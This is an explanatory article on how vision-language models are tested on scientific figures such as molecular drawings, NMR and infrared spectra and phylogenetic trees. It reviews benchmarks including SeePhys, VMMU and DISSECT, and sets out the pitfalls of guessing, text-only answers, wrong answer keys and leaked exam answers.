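# How AI models are tested on scientific figures: diagrams, molecular structures, spectra and phylogenetic trees

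## What these figures encode and how models are tested on them

Vision-language models are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, and many benchmarks now include science questions with figures. Much of this testing has used diagrams from physics and mathematics, such as a block on a slope or a triangle with one unknown angle. A growing number of benchmarks instead use figures from chemistry and biology, including spectra, evolutionary trees, laboratory images and drawings of molecules.

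Chemists and biologists read these figures using conventions that determine which details matter, and understanding a benchmark score requires knowing a few of them. For example, changing one stroke in a drawing of a molecule can change the correct answer, but swapping two branches that meet at the same node of an evolutionary tree does not.

### Structural formulas

A structural formula is a drawing of a molecule in which lines are bonds, and unlabelled corners and line ends are carbon atoms. Hexane, a component of petrol, is drawn as a zigzag of five lines with no letters. Its four corners and two ends are its six carbons. Each carbon forms four bonds, and the reader infers that any bonds not drawn are to hydrogen. Hexane therefore has three hydrogens at each end and two at each corner, fourteen in all. Two parallel lines are a double bond, which counts as two of a carbon's four bonds.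 Other elements appear as their chemical symbols, usually with their hydrogens beside them, as in OH or NH₂.

A structure diagram leaves out a good part of the molecule, and what it does show can be ambiguous. Brecher (2008), in *Graphical representation standards for chemical structure diagrams*, set out the drawing rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the body that standardises chemical notation. Brecher points out that a plain line might be a single bond, half of a double bond, an iodine atom (symbol I) or a minus sign. A long zigzag might be seventeen connected carbons or, in principle, four tungsten atoms (WWWW). The reader can tell which is meant only from the rest of the drawing. Brecher also advised chemists to think of the computer programs of the day as a very specific and "fairly stupid" audience.

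Chemists use special strokes to show a molecule's three-dimensional shape on flat paper. *Graphical representation of stereochemical configuration* (Brecher, 2006) gives the IUPAC convention. A plain line shows a bond in the plane of the paper, a solid wedge shows one pointing towards the viewer, and a hashed wedge (a row of short stripes) shows one pointing behind the paper. The narrow end of the wedge sits at the stereocentre, an atom whose neighbours can be arranged in space in two different ways.

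In a drawing of the amino acid alanine, the style of a single bond can determine which of two molecules is shown. Alanine's central carbon has four different partners, which are an amino group (NH₂), a methyl group (CH₃), a carboxyl group (COOH) and a hydrogen that the drawing usually omits. Suppose the methyl group is at the lower left, the carboxyl group at the lower right and the amino group straight up. If the bond to the amino group is a hashed wedge, the drawing shows L-alanine, the form found in proteins. If the wedge is solid, it shows D-alanine, the mirror image. The two molecules have the same atoms and the same topology, meaning which parts connect to which, but no rotation will make one match the other. Such differences can have large effects. Brecher's example is carvone, which smells of caraway in one mirror form and of spearmint in the other.

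Hashed wedges in older figures can be ambiguous because chemists used to read them in two opposite ways. Some placed the narrow end in the plane of the paper, and others placed the wide end there. Brecher concedes that a reader cannot tell from the drawing alone which convention was intended. A model or a chemist following the modern convention perfectly could therefore misread a figure from an old paper.

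For computers, chemists often replace the drawing with SMILES, a line of text that encodes a molecule's atoms and bonds. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is `CCO`, which lists two carbons and an oxygen and again leaves the hydrogens implied. It can also be written from the other end, as `OCC`. SMILES can record the direction of a wedge too. L-alanine is `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` and D-alanine is `N[C@H](C)C(=O)O`, which differ by one @ sign. The meaning of the sign depends on the order in which the surrounding groups are written, so L-alanine can also be written with a single @, as `N[C@H](C(=O)O)C`, if the carboxyl group comes before the methyl group. Because comparing two SMILES strings letter by letter is an unreliable way to tell whether they encode the same molecule, software first converts both to one standard ("canonical") form.

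### Spectra

A spectrum plots a sample's response to radiation or the masses of its fragments, and chemists use it to infer molecular structure. Three kinds appear most often below.

Proton nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) records how the hydrogen nuclei in a sample respond to radio waves inside a strong magnet. The horizontal axis is in parts per million (ppm) and increases from right to left, with zero at the right, where the reference compound tetramethylsilane absorbs. Hydrogens in the same surroundings share one signal. Maricopa Community Colleges' *¹H NMR Spectra and Interpretation (Part I)* uses methyl acetate as an example, which has six hydrogens but only two signals. The methyl group beside the carbon–oxygen double bond produces the signal at 2.0 ppm, and the methyl group on the other oxygen produces the one at 3.6 ppm. Counting signals can distinguish molecules made of the same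 atoms. For example, dimethylbenzene, a benzene ring with two methyl groups, has two, three or four signals depending on where the methyl groups sit on the ring.

In a proton NMR spectrum, a signal's position, area and splitting all carry information, and course notes from Utah Tech University stress that students must use all three together. The area under a signal is proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce it. Splitting usually follows what UT Dallas teaches as the n+1 rule, under which n hydrogens on the adjacent carbons split a signal into n+1 peaks. A CH₃ group next to a CH₂ group therefore appears as a cluster of three peaks. A reader who counts those peaks as three signals has misread the figure before doing any chemical reasoning.

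An infrared spectrum shows which frequencies of infrared light the bonds in a molecule absorb. The vertical axis is the percentage of light that passes through, so absorptions point downwards, and the horizontal axis (wavenumber, in cm⁻¹) again decreases from left to right. KPU's *IR Spectrum and Characteristic Absorption Bands* uses the example of 2-hexanone, whose carbon–oxygen double bond produces a deep band at 1716 cm⁻¹. The OH group of an alcohol produces a band between about 3200 and 3600 cm⁻¹, and its breadth helps to distinguish it from the narrower band of an NH group in the same region. The part of the spectrum below about 1400 cm⁻¹, called the fingerprint region, is crowded, and chemists mostly match it against a library of known spectra.

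A mass spectrometer knocks electrons off molecules, many of which then break up, and sorts the charged pieces by mass. The result is a bar chart with mass-to-charge ratio (m/z) along the bottom and relative abundance up the side. The tallest bar, the base peak, counts as 100%, and the bar for the unbroken molecule is the molecular ion. These can be different bars, though beginners tend to assume they are the same. In the propane spectrum in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Principles of Mass Spectrometry*, the molecular ion at 44 is only about 30% as high as the base peak at 29, which is what remains after the molecule loses a CH₃ group of mass 15.

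Chemists combine such spectra to identify an unknown molecule, and this task has its own benchmarks. Giving a model the plot tests different skills from giving it a peak list, which is the same spectrum written as text. The peak list for methyl acetate would be "2.0 ppm, 3 hydrogens, single peak; 3.6 ppm, 3 hydrogens, single peak". Whoever wrote the list has already found the peaks, measured them and decided which ones are noise, so doing well on peak lists shows some ability in chemistry but doesn't show that a model can read a plot.

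### Phylogenetic trees

A phylogenetic tree is a branching diagram of the inferred ancestry of species or genes. The tips are usually living species but can be extinct ones. Lines connect the tips to branching points, called nodes, which represent inferred ancestors. *Common Methods for Phylogenetic Tree Construction and Their Implementation in R* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the root as the node for the most recent common ancestor of every tip in the tree. Trees without a root show how the tips connect but not the direction of evolution. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.

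*Teaching Tree-Thinking to Undergraduate Biology Students* uses a tree of four species. C and D are each other's closest relatives, B branched off before C and D separated, and A branched off before B. To compare two relationships, a reader traces the lines back from the tips to the node where they meet. The lines from C and D meet first. The line from B meets both of them at the same deeper node, so B is as closely related to C as to D.

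If a tree's tips stand in the order A, B, C, D, swapping the two branches above the node that joins C and D changes the order to A, B, D, C. B now sits next to D instead of C, but the tree shows the same ancestry because every pair of lines still meets at the same node. A rooted tree in which every node splits in two has one node fewer than it has tips, and each node can turn independently, like a joint in a hanging mobile. A tree with n tips can therefore be drawn in 2ⁿ⁻¹ orders, which is eight for four species and 128 for eight. The same tree can also have square or diagonal branches, or be drawn as a circle.

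People often misread phylogenetic trees. One of the most common misconceptions, according to Gregory (2008) in *Understanding Evolutionary Trees*, is that the order of the tips carries information. Readers who see frogs next to fishes, with humans at the far end, tend to conclude that frogs are more closely related to fishes than humans are. Frogs and humans are in fact equally related to fishes, because they share an ancestor that lived after their line split from that of the fishes. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell (2020), in *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small*, drew one tree of eight animals in four ways and remarked that even some experienced evolutionary biologists struggle to check that such drawings match. A model's low score on this kind of question would therefore need to be compared with a human score.

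Branch length has a less fixed meaning than branching order. Geneious' *Phylogenetic tree representation*, part of a software manual, describes it as a measure of divergence, usually the number of changes per position in a genetic sequence. According to a Macmillan textbook caption, it may also represent time or have no meaning. Numbers beside the branches may instead show the investigator's statistical confidence in that part of the tree. A reader has to look for a scale bar or caption before measuring branches.

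A Newick string encodes a tree as text, using nested brackets. The four-species tree is `(A,(B,(C,D)));`. *Library of efficient algorithms for phylogenetic analysis* (da Silva, 2020) gives the grammar: brackets enclose the descendants of a node, commas separate siblings, a colon introduces a branch length and a semicolon closes the tree. As with SMILES, the same object can be written in many ways, and `(((D,C),B),A);` is the same tree with the branches at every node swapped. Scoring a tree that a model has reconstructed from a picture therefore requires a measure that ignores the order of siblings.

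### How much the labels give away

A labelled anatomical drawing works differently. If the heart were erased from a textbook diagram, leaving only labels such as "aorta" and "left ventricle", a student who has taken the course could still answer many questions about it, such as which chamber pumps blood to the body. The student needs the drawing only when the labels are single letters and the question is which part is C.

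Without its lines, a drawing of alanine is just a few letters, which are the same for both mirror forms. A spectrum without its curve is just axes. A phylogenetic tree without its lines still has names at its tips, and a model that has learned from biology texts that cats and humans are mammals can place them without following any lines. It can't do this when the species are unfamiliar or the tips are labeled A to H. Two benchmarks of "phylogenetic tree questions" can therefore differ completely in how much tree reading they require.

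Flipping a phylogenetic tree left to right, with its names kept legible, doesn't change the ancestry it shows, but flipping a drawing of L-alanine turns it into D-alanine. People who train image models on photographs often add flipped copies to get more data, reasonably assuming that a flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat. That assumption fails for molecules drawn with wedges.

### From picture to score

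A digital image is a grid of coloured pixels. A typical vision-language model divides the grid into small squares, and a neural network called an image encoder converts each square into a list of numbers. Another step converts these lists into the form the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence and produces its answer piece by piece. It does not have to write out a molecule's atoms and bonds, or a tree's nodes and branches, before answering, although it may do so.

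Cutting an image 448 pixels wide and high into squares 14 pixels wide gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares. Many systems shrink large images to keep this number down. Shrinking does little harm to a photograph of a cat, but in a structural formula the stripes of a hashed wedge may be only two or three pixels apart. After shrinking, they can blur together and look like a solid wedge, which would represent a different molecule. Some newer models can crop and enlarge part of a figure before answering, so scores also depend on whether the testers allowed this.

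Multiple choice is the simplest format to score: a program compares the chosen letter with the correct one. Its weakness is that guessing pays. Chance level is the accuracy that random guessing would reach, such as 25% with four options or 50% with two. If a model has the answer to a fraction p of the questions and guesses blindly among k options on the rest, its accuracy s will be about

s = p + (1 − p)/k, and so p = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

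If a model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, a score of 40% on four-option questions means it could answer only 20% of them. This estimate is rough, since a model that can rule out two wrong options has a better than one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. Scores also vary more by chance on small tests. On 100 four-option questions, random guessing will usually score between about 17% and 33%, so a score of 30% is no evidence that a model can read the figures.

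Short-answer questions ask for a number, a name or a string, so guessing usually doesn't help, but if most of the spectra in a test have four signals, a guess of "four" will often be right. These answers are harder to mark, because a program has to accept 1716 and perhaps 1715, or `OCC` as well as `CCO`, which describe the same molecule. For longer answers, testers often use a second language model as a judge. It receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response is correct. This is inexpensive and copes with varied wording, but the judge can be wrong, particularly when a correct and an incorrect answer differ by one character. Testers usually check the judge by having people mark a sample of the same answers.

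Whatever the format, a good score does not establish that the model used the figure. To check this, testers need a text-only score, which is the model's accuracy when it gets the question without the image. Suppose a model gets 60% on four-option questions with the images and 45% without them. Both scores are far above the 25% expected from guessing, but the images added only 15 points. The rest comes from background knowledge, hints in the wording and luck. Even the 15-point gap is an inexact measure of how well the model reads figures, because the model may correctly read a tree on a question it could have answered without the image, and that would not widen the gap.

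Wrong answers are similarly ambiguous, because they can come from misreading the figure (a reading error), faulty reasoning or missing knowledge. If a model names D-alanine when the drawing shows L-alanine, it may have mistaken the hashed wedge for a solid one, or it may have read the wedge correctly and then worked out the wrong name. Testers cannot distinguish these errors if they record only the final answer.

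## Questions taken from school and university exams

The oldest way to build a benchmark of figures is to collect questions that examiners and textbook authors have written. An exam paper comes with its figures, usually an answer key, and sometimes a record of how students did. Collecting exam papers is much cheaper than commissioning new questions and quickly covers a lot of coursework.

The Allen Institute for AI released AI2D in 2016, with about 5,000 diagrams from primary-school science, such as food webs and life cycles, and about 15,000 multiple-choice questions about them. ScienceQA followed in 2022 with about 21,000 questions from school lessons in natural science, social science and language, roughly half of them with a picture. MMMU (2023) has about 11,500 university-level questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. Because it covers so many subjects, it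 has relatively few questions on any one science. *SeePhys* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts 443 physics questions in MMMU, compared with 3,215 in ScienceQA.

Recent models answer most of the questions on these tests correctly, so scores have limited room to rise. OpenAI reported 94% on AI2D for GPT-4o in 2024. On MMMU, the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images scored about 56%, and OpenAI reported 84% for GPT-5 in 2025.

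Many exam questions with a picture can be solved without it, and this is more common in some sciences than in others. For *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), eight experts collected graduate-level problems from competitions and textbooks and kept only those where the picture was necessary or greatly simplified the solution. Of the 283 problems they kept, 111 were in engineering, 94 in physics and only 25 in chemistry. The table of subjects doesn't list biology separately because the experts had dropped many biology problems that could be solved from the text alone. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, correctly answered 38.3% of the problems that had written answers, a result that mostly concerns engineering and physics.

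### Physics: SeePhys and its successor

SeePhys is the usual benchmark for physics figures. It has 2,000 questions and 2,245 images, ranging in level from middle school to the exams that American universities set for doctoral students. Xiang and colleagues took the questions from Cambridge school papers, the international and Chinese physics olympiads (competitions for secondary-school students), university textbooks and those doctoral exams. They sorted the figures into 21 types, including circuit diagrams, light paths and Feynman diagrams, which represent particle interactions. They also rewrote multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones so that models would gain little by guessing.

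When SeePhys appeared in May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at 54.9%, while o4-mini scored 51.9% and GPT-4o 21.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 69.6% of the middle-school questions and 44.2% of the doctoral ones.

Physicists had labelled three quarters of the questions as impossible to solve without the figure. On these, o4-mini scored 46.5% with the figure, 40.5% with a written description instead, and 29.9% with neither. Guessing can't explain a score of 29.9% on open questions. Perhaps the labels were too strict, or the model assumed the standard version of a familiar problem and was often right, or it had seen the questions before. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. When Xiang and colleagues put the question and figure together in one image, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 49.0% to 21.0%, below the 32.0% it scored with no figure.

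A single physics score also doesn't show how much accuracy varies by figure type. Even without its best and worst types, o4-mini's accuracy varied by 31 points across the remaining types.

The SeePhys project's leaderboard later added GPT-5 at 63.2%, against 86.5% for human experts. The two scores probably don't cover the same questions. GPT-5's score is for all 2,000, while the human percentages at each level match whole numbers of correct answers on a 200-question subset (17 of 18 at high school level, for example), and those correct answers add up to 173 of 200.

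In *Multimodal Reasoning for Science*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached 66.0% on that subset and won the 2025 SeePhys competition. One model described the figure using a fixed template, and another solved the problem from the description and the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 58.0%. Two points of the improvement, or four questions, came from strict rules for formatting the answer, which are unrelated to reading figures.

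The successor, *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,000 new problems, each in four versions. The first version is all text. The second moves the structure of the physical system, such as how a circuit's components connect, into a picture. The third also moves the labels and values into the picture, and the fourth puts everything, including a handwritten problem statement, into one image. The physics and the answer stay the same, so any drop in score between versions comes from how the problem is presented.

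The models' average accuracy fell from 49.2% on the first version to 35.8% on the fourth. Moving the structure lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and moving the labels and values lowered it by another 7.4. Models are apparently worse at matching "5 kg" to the right block than at recognizing that there are two blocks and a pulley. On a 200-problem subset, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 74.0% to 46.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 71.0% to 66.5%. A hundred Chinese high-school students did about equally well on the first version of the same subset (54.0%) and the last (56.0%).

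Much of this loss may be recoverable, at least for figures such as pulleys and circuits, which are fairly easy to put into words. *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (Kwak, Jo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won the July 2026 competition on this benchmark. The system first converts most figures into text, including a file that records the drawing as shapes and coordinates. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then solve the problem separately, and the system picks the answer that most of them agree on. It scored 80.2% on the public questions, against 64.3% for a single model, and 74.3% on the private ones. During development it scored 80.5% on the all-text version and 78.0% on the version with structure and values in the picture. That 2.5-point gap is small, since resubmitting nearly identical answers could move a score by up to 1.5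 points.

### VMMU: physics, chemistry and biology in one exam

In *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested physics, chemistry and biology under the same conditions, which makes their results more useful for comparing subjects. VMMU has 2,548 multiple-choice questions in Vietnamese. The school questions cover mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and geography, and come from the national high-school graduation exam, official sample papers and provincial mock exams. The rest are from driving tests and IQ puzzles. The published percentages imply 361 physics, 302 chemistry and 341 biology questions.

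The model receives each question as a single image containing the text, answer options and figure. Software cut the exam papers into single questions and discarded those that were only text. Three native speakers then checked every item. A later check found that 185 questions (7%) could still be answered from the text alone.

Dang and colleagues compared models they class as open-source with closed models, which are available only through a company's service. They split the closed models into those that answer directly and "thinking" models, which first write out a long chain of reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

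| | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average over all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.7 | 24.4 | 24.7 | 25.9 |
| Open-source models (10) | 33.8 | 34.5 | 30.6 | 37.4 |
| Closed models answering directly (3) | 50.4 | 58.6 | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Closed thinking models (4) | 73.5 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, the best of these | 81.2 | 91.7 | 80.9 | 86.3 |
| Average student | 66.7 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 66.5 |
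| Top student | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |

The student rows are a rough guide because they come from the national results for 2024, when students sat a complete exam, including questions without figures, rather than this selection. Their overall average also leaves out the driving test and the IQ puzzles, and the puzzles were the models' worst subject. Still, a national exam provides scores from a whole year group, which few research teams could collect themselves. The thinking models probably do better than an average school-leaver in all three sciences but worse than the best students.

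Because every question is a picture of a page, a model could fail by misreading the Vietnamese. Dang and colleagues tested for this by asking models to transcribe 210 of the pages. Five closed models got about 9% of words wrong on average. Ten open-source models averaged 85%, a figure inflated by a few that produced long stretches of invented text. Poor text reading explains some of the open-source models' failures, but not the differences among the closed models. Gemini 3 Pro made slightly more transcription errors than GPT-4.1 (9.3% of words against 7.0%) and still scored 35 points higher on the benchmark.

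Dang and colleagues conclude that the closed models' remaining difficulty is finding the relevant part of the figure and reasoning about it. The transcription test only partly supports this, because models were told to leave out figures and tables, so a model could transcribe the question perfectly and still misread a number on an axis.

In a second test, eleven models received the question as typed text and the figure as a separate cropped image. Average accuracy rose from 52.9% to 60.9%. The open-source models gained 9.7 points, the closed models that answered directly gained 8.6, and the two thinking models gained 2.1. The models no longer had to read the page or find the figure on it, and either change could have produced the gain. The page format made little difference to Gemini 3 Pro, which rose from 86.3% to 87.9%.

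### Why chemistry looks easy

All three groups of models scored higher in chemistry than in any other science. Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points higher in chemistry than in biology, a gap too large to be luck with about 300 questions in each subject. However, the chemistry questions that Dang and colleagues print as examples use tables as their figures, one of reactions and one of voltages. Their biology examples are pedigrees, which are family diagrams showing who inherited a trait. Solving one requires tracing lines between relatives. A high chemistry score on questions like these shows that models can read tables, but it isn't evidence that they can read drawings of molecules, where they would have to tell a hashed wedge from a solid one.

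In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern when they ran fourteen models on thirteen recent olympiad papers in the three sciences. In chemistry, the models earned 63.3% of the marks on questions that depended on a visual and 83.1% on the others, compared with 77.6% and 79.7% in physics. The models did especially poorly on stereochemistry, the three-dimensional arrangement that wedges represent, scoring 34.7%. In biology, they earned 91.4% on biochemistry but 64.3% on interpreting experimental data.

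Those gaps are suggestive, but they don't measure how well models interpret images, because for nine of the thirteen papers the models received only text, with descriptions in place of the figures. Questions about molecular structures may also be harder however the structure is presented, and the answer is often itself a structure that the model has to specify exactly. The comparison does show that "chemistry" is too coarse a category, since the subject can land at either end of a ranking depending on whether a paper is full of tables or structural formulas.

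### Wrong keys and leaked answers

The answer key is wrong for both chemistry questions that Dang and colleagues print as model failures. One question gives the voltages of three cells built from pairs of metals: 0.20 V for X and Y, 0.60 V for M and Y, and 0.30 V for M and Z. The first metal in each pair gives up electrons more readily, and the voltage shows by how much. M is therefore the strongest reducing agent, followed by Z (0.30 V behind), X (0.40 V) and Y (0.60 V). Gemini 3 Pro chose that order, but the key lists M as the weakest. The other question asks which four substances gave the reactions in a table. The key lists the fourth as sucrose, but the table records a silver deposit, which sucrose does not produce. Gemini 3 Pro's answer had fructose, which does produce one.

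Two examples aren't enough to show how common such mistakes are. But Gemini 3 Pro was marked wrong on only about 25 of the 302 chemistry questions, and at least two of those answers were correct. As models improve, a larger share of their recorded errors will be of this kind. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined this problem in text-only physics benchmarks. Experts sorted the reported errors into model mistakes, grading mistakes and flaws in the questions or keys. After re-grading, the leading benchmarks were close to saturated. The study included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but there are few results on exam questions with figures for models released since mid-2026.

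Another weakness of published exams is that their answers are often online and may be in a model's training data. When Dang and colleagues withheld the figures, Gemini 3 Pro labelled 253 of the questions from exam collections as remembered. They could match only 56 of these to the original source, and removing those 56 changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 points. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the check catches only questions that the model labels as remembered, and removing 2% of a test can hardly change the average.

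An exam held after a model's release is a stronger check. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Zhao and colleagues gave it the international olympiad papers of July 2026 as original page images. It averaged 29.75 out of 30 in physics and 54.8 out of 60 in chemistry. The human winners in 2025 scored 29.2 and 57.1 on that year's papers. Zhao and colleagues caution that they don't know when the exact versions they tested were last trained, and another AI model did the marking. Even so, scores this high would be hard to explain by memorised answers alone.

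Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report far lower scores on olympiad-level physics in *PhysElite*. They collected 11,586 problems from the training materials of 15 prize-winning students, hoping that models would have seen fewer of them. The best model, Grok 4.2, answered 33.7% correctly, while the students averaged 48.5%. Models may have scored higher on the official olympiads partly because the answers had leaked, but the marking may also have contributed, since Zhao and colleagues gave partial credit and Xu and colleagues counted only correct final answers. Xu and colleagues also tested somewhat older models. PhysElite is of very little use as a test of figure reading, because o3-mini came third with 26.2% without receiving any diagrams, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which did receive them.

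Exam figures are also unusually tidy. An examiner drawing a circuit shows what the student needs and leaves out nearly everything else, and the SeePhys team also rejected decorative pictures. A laboratory spectrum may have noise, overlapping signals and solvent peaks, and nobody has checked that it contains enough information to determine a single answer. The public part of the SeePhys Pro competition does include 30 questions based on photographs. Kwak and colleagues found that neither converting the figures to text nor combining several models measurably improved performance on these questions.

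## Experiments that remove or replace the image

Researchers can find out how much of a score comes from the figure by keeping the question the same, changing what the model receives with it, and comparing the scores. The simplest change is to withhold the figure, which gives the text-only score. Other experiments replace the figure with a description or a SMILES string, add an expert's notes to it, or black out part of it.

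Models score high on some of the best-known benchmarks even without the images. *MMGist* (2026) gave five small recent models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only the text of the questions. They averaged 66.7% on AI2D, the set of primary-school diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. AI2D questions have four options, so after allowing for guesses, the models could answer roughly 56% of them without a diagram. The paper attributes this to hints in the wording and to background knowledge. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models without images to find and remove the questions they could answer anyway.

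Text-only scores also depend on what testers tell the model. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models will describe images they were not given, and that their text-only scores fall when testers tell them to guess. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Mirage Probes* that models answer questions about missing images confidently and often correctly. Two teams can therefore get different text-only scores from the same questions if only one tells the model that the image is missing.

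### DISSECT: five versions of each question

*DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions for Indian pupils in grades 9 to 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18). The questions come from textbooks, exam papers and question banks, and annotators removed any they judged a person could answer without the figure. The figures include molecules, reaction mechanisms, apparatus, cells, anatomical drawings and phylogenetic trees.

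Each model answered every question in five versions. The first has the figure and the question text, and the second has only the text. In the third, the model receives one image with the question printed on it, as in VMMU. The fourth, which Kukreja and colleagues call the human oracle, adds an annotator's written notes on the figure. In the fifth, the model oracle, the model first describes the figure while seeing the question, but is told not to answer it. It then answers from its description, without the figure.

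The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-5 and for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best open-source model in the study.

| What the model receives | GPT-5, chemistry | GPT-5, biology | Qwen, chemistry | Qwen, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: figure and question text | 71.2 | 78.3 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| T: question text only | 24.3 | 51.2 | 21.6 | 47.9 |
| V: one image containing both | 62.4 | 71.1 | 54.7 | 65.2 |
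| H: figure, text and expert notes | 79.1 | 84.2 | 75.3 | 80.1 |
| M: text and the model's own description | 72.0 | 78.9 | 69.4 | 75.8 |

Kukreja and colleagues combine these accuracies into five measures:

- Language prior gap = T / F, the part of the score that the model can reach from text alone.
- Extraction gap = F − V, the loss when the model must read the question off the image.
- Perception gap = H − F, the gain from an expert's notes.
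- Integration gap = M − F, the gain from working from a description instead of the figure.
- Perception fidelity = H − M, the amount by which the model's description falls short of the expert's notes.

Two of the names are misleading, because the language prior gap is a ratio and a high perception fidelity value means poor fidelity.

### How much the question text gives away

In DISSECT, when the figure was missing, models kept on average 37% of their chemistry score and 68% of their biology score. Kukreja and colleagues attribute this difference to the wording of the questions, since a model can't name "this compound" without seeing it but can answer many questions about anatomy from memory.

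These ratios count lucky guesses as knowledge. Correcting both scores for guessing, with a chance level of c, changes the ratio to

(T − c)/(F − c).

If every question had four options, guessing would score 25% on average. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers GPT-5's ratio of text-only accuracy to accuracy with the image. In chemistry the ratio falls from 0.34 to (24.3 − 25)/(71.2 − 25), or about zero. In biology it falls from 0.65 to (51.2 − 25)/(78.3 − 25), or about 0.49. GPT-5 would then have done no better than guessing on the chemistry questions when it had only the text.

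However, the assumption is too strong, because DISSECT mixes multiple-choice and numerical questions, and Kukreja and colleagues don't report how many there are of each. Their scoring program also accepts the letters A to E, so some questions may have five options. The weakest model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, scored only 14.2% in chemistry without the figures, well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Either many of the questions are numerical or the model often gave unusable answers, which count as wrong.

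If instead all the questions were numerical, guessing would gain almost nothing and the uncorrected ratios would stand. GPT-5's true ratio therefore probably lies between 0 and 0.34 in chemistry and between 0.49 and 0.65 in biology. These ranges don't overlap, so the finding still holds that GPT-5 can answer a much larger part of this biology set than of the chemistry set without the image.

It is less clear how far this holds beyond the set. The difference may depend as much on how textbook authors word their questions, or how strictly the annotators filtered them, as on the figures, though Kukreja and colleagues call chemistry "irreducibly visual". One of the two sample questions printed in full passed the filter even though it can be answered without its picture of the electrolysis cell. It asks for the concentration of tin ions left in the solution after electrolysis, and the text gives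 the volume, starting concentration, current and time. A solver multiplies current by time to get the charge, converts that to moles of electrons, halves it to get the moles of tin removed, and subtracts, which gives 0.514 moles per litre.

Kukreja and colleagues acknowledge that the text is nearly enough to answer this question, but they expect the question's language prior gap to be about 0. Their formula should give about 1, because a model that can do the calculation will do it equally well with or without the image.

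The paper makes a similar mistake about model size. It concludes that larger models exploit the text more, citing a fall in the chemistry ratio from 0.46 for the smallest InternVL3 model to 0.34 for the largest. A falling ratio suggests the opposite. The largest model did score higher than the smallest on text alone (21.1% against 15.3%), but the difference was far greater with the figures (62.4% against 33.6%).

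### Describing the figure before answering

All the open-source models in DISSECT did better answering from their own descriptions of a figure than from the figure itself. The gain averaged about 8 points in chemistry and 6 in biology. The three closed models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) gained less than a point. Kukreja and colleagues infer that open-source models extract enough information from the figure but fail to use it while reasoning.

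The models might have improved simply because writing a description gave them an extra step. Kukreja and colleagues tested this with three control experiments in chemistry. They asked models to reason step by step with the figure in view, switched on a built-in "thinking" mode where available, and had models describe the figure and then answer with it present in both steps. InternVL3-78B, for example, scored 68.9% with its description alone, compared with 62.4% when it answered directly, 64.7% with step-by-step reasoning, and 63.6% with both its description and the figure.

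For the last two scores, the model had the same kind of description, but it scored 5.3 points higher without the figure. Extra work can't explain that gain. Perhaps the model pays less attention to its own description when the figure is there, though the experiment doesn't test this.

In Kukreja and colleagues' table, step-by-step reasoning closes 35% of the gap for InternVL3-78B, and thinking mode closes more than 60% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B (3.5 of 5.6 points). Both results exceed the paper's claim that reasoning explains at most a quarter of the gap. However, the Qwen result may not compare a model with itself, because the paper attributes the thinking mode to QwQ and Qwen3-VL, which are different models from the same company. The evidence that models have a separate difficulty using the figure is stronger for the open-source models without a thinking mode.

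The results for the three closed models, each from a different company, are oddly regular. All have an integration gap in chemistry of exactly 0.8 points, and all score exactly 2.6 points lower when answering from their descriptions than when reasoning step by step. On 7,000 questions, chance alone would normally make such differences vary by a few tenths of a point. Outsiders can't yet check the results because Kukreja and colleagues have released only samples of the questions.

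### Where the DISSECT numbers disagree

Several averages in the text of DISSECT don't match its main table. The text refers to 18 models, 15 of them open-source, but the table and the list of models both have 17, 14 of them open-source. A missing model might explain small differences, such as the chemistry integration gap, which is 7.8 points in the text and 8.1 in the table. It can't explain the differences below in H − M, the number of points by which the expert's notes beat the model's own description.

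| | Stated in the text | Recomputed from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, open-source models | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Chemistry, closed models | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Biology, open-source models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Biology, closed models | 4.1 | 5.6 |

The table shows that closed models lose more information than open-source models when they describe a figure. Kukreja and colleagues conclude the opposite, and suggest that closed models' image encoders process dense chemical symbols better. The gap is larger in chemistry than in biology for both groups, although for open-source models the difference is 0.8 points rather than 2.2. The stated average extraction gap in chemistry, 9.7 points, also disagrees with the table, where the average is 8.6 and the largest value for any model is 9.2.

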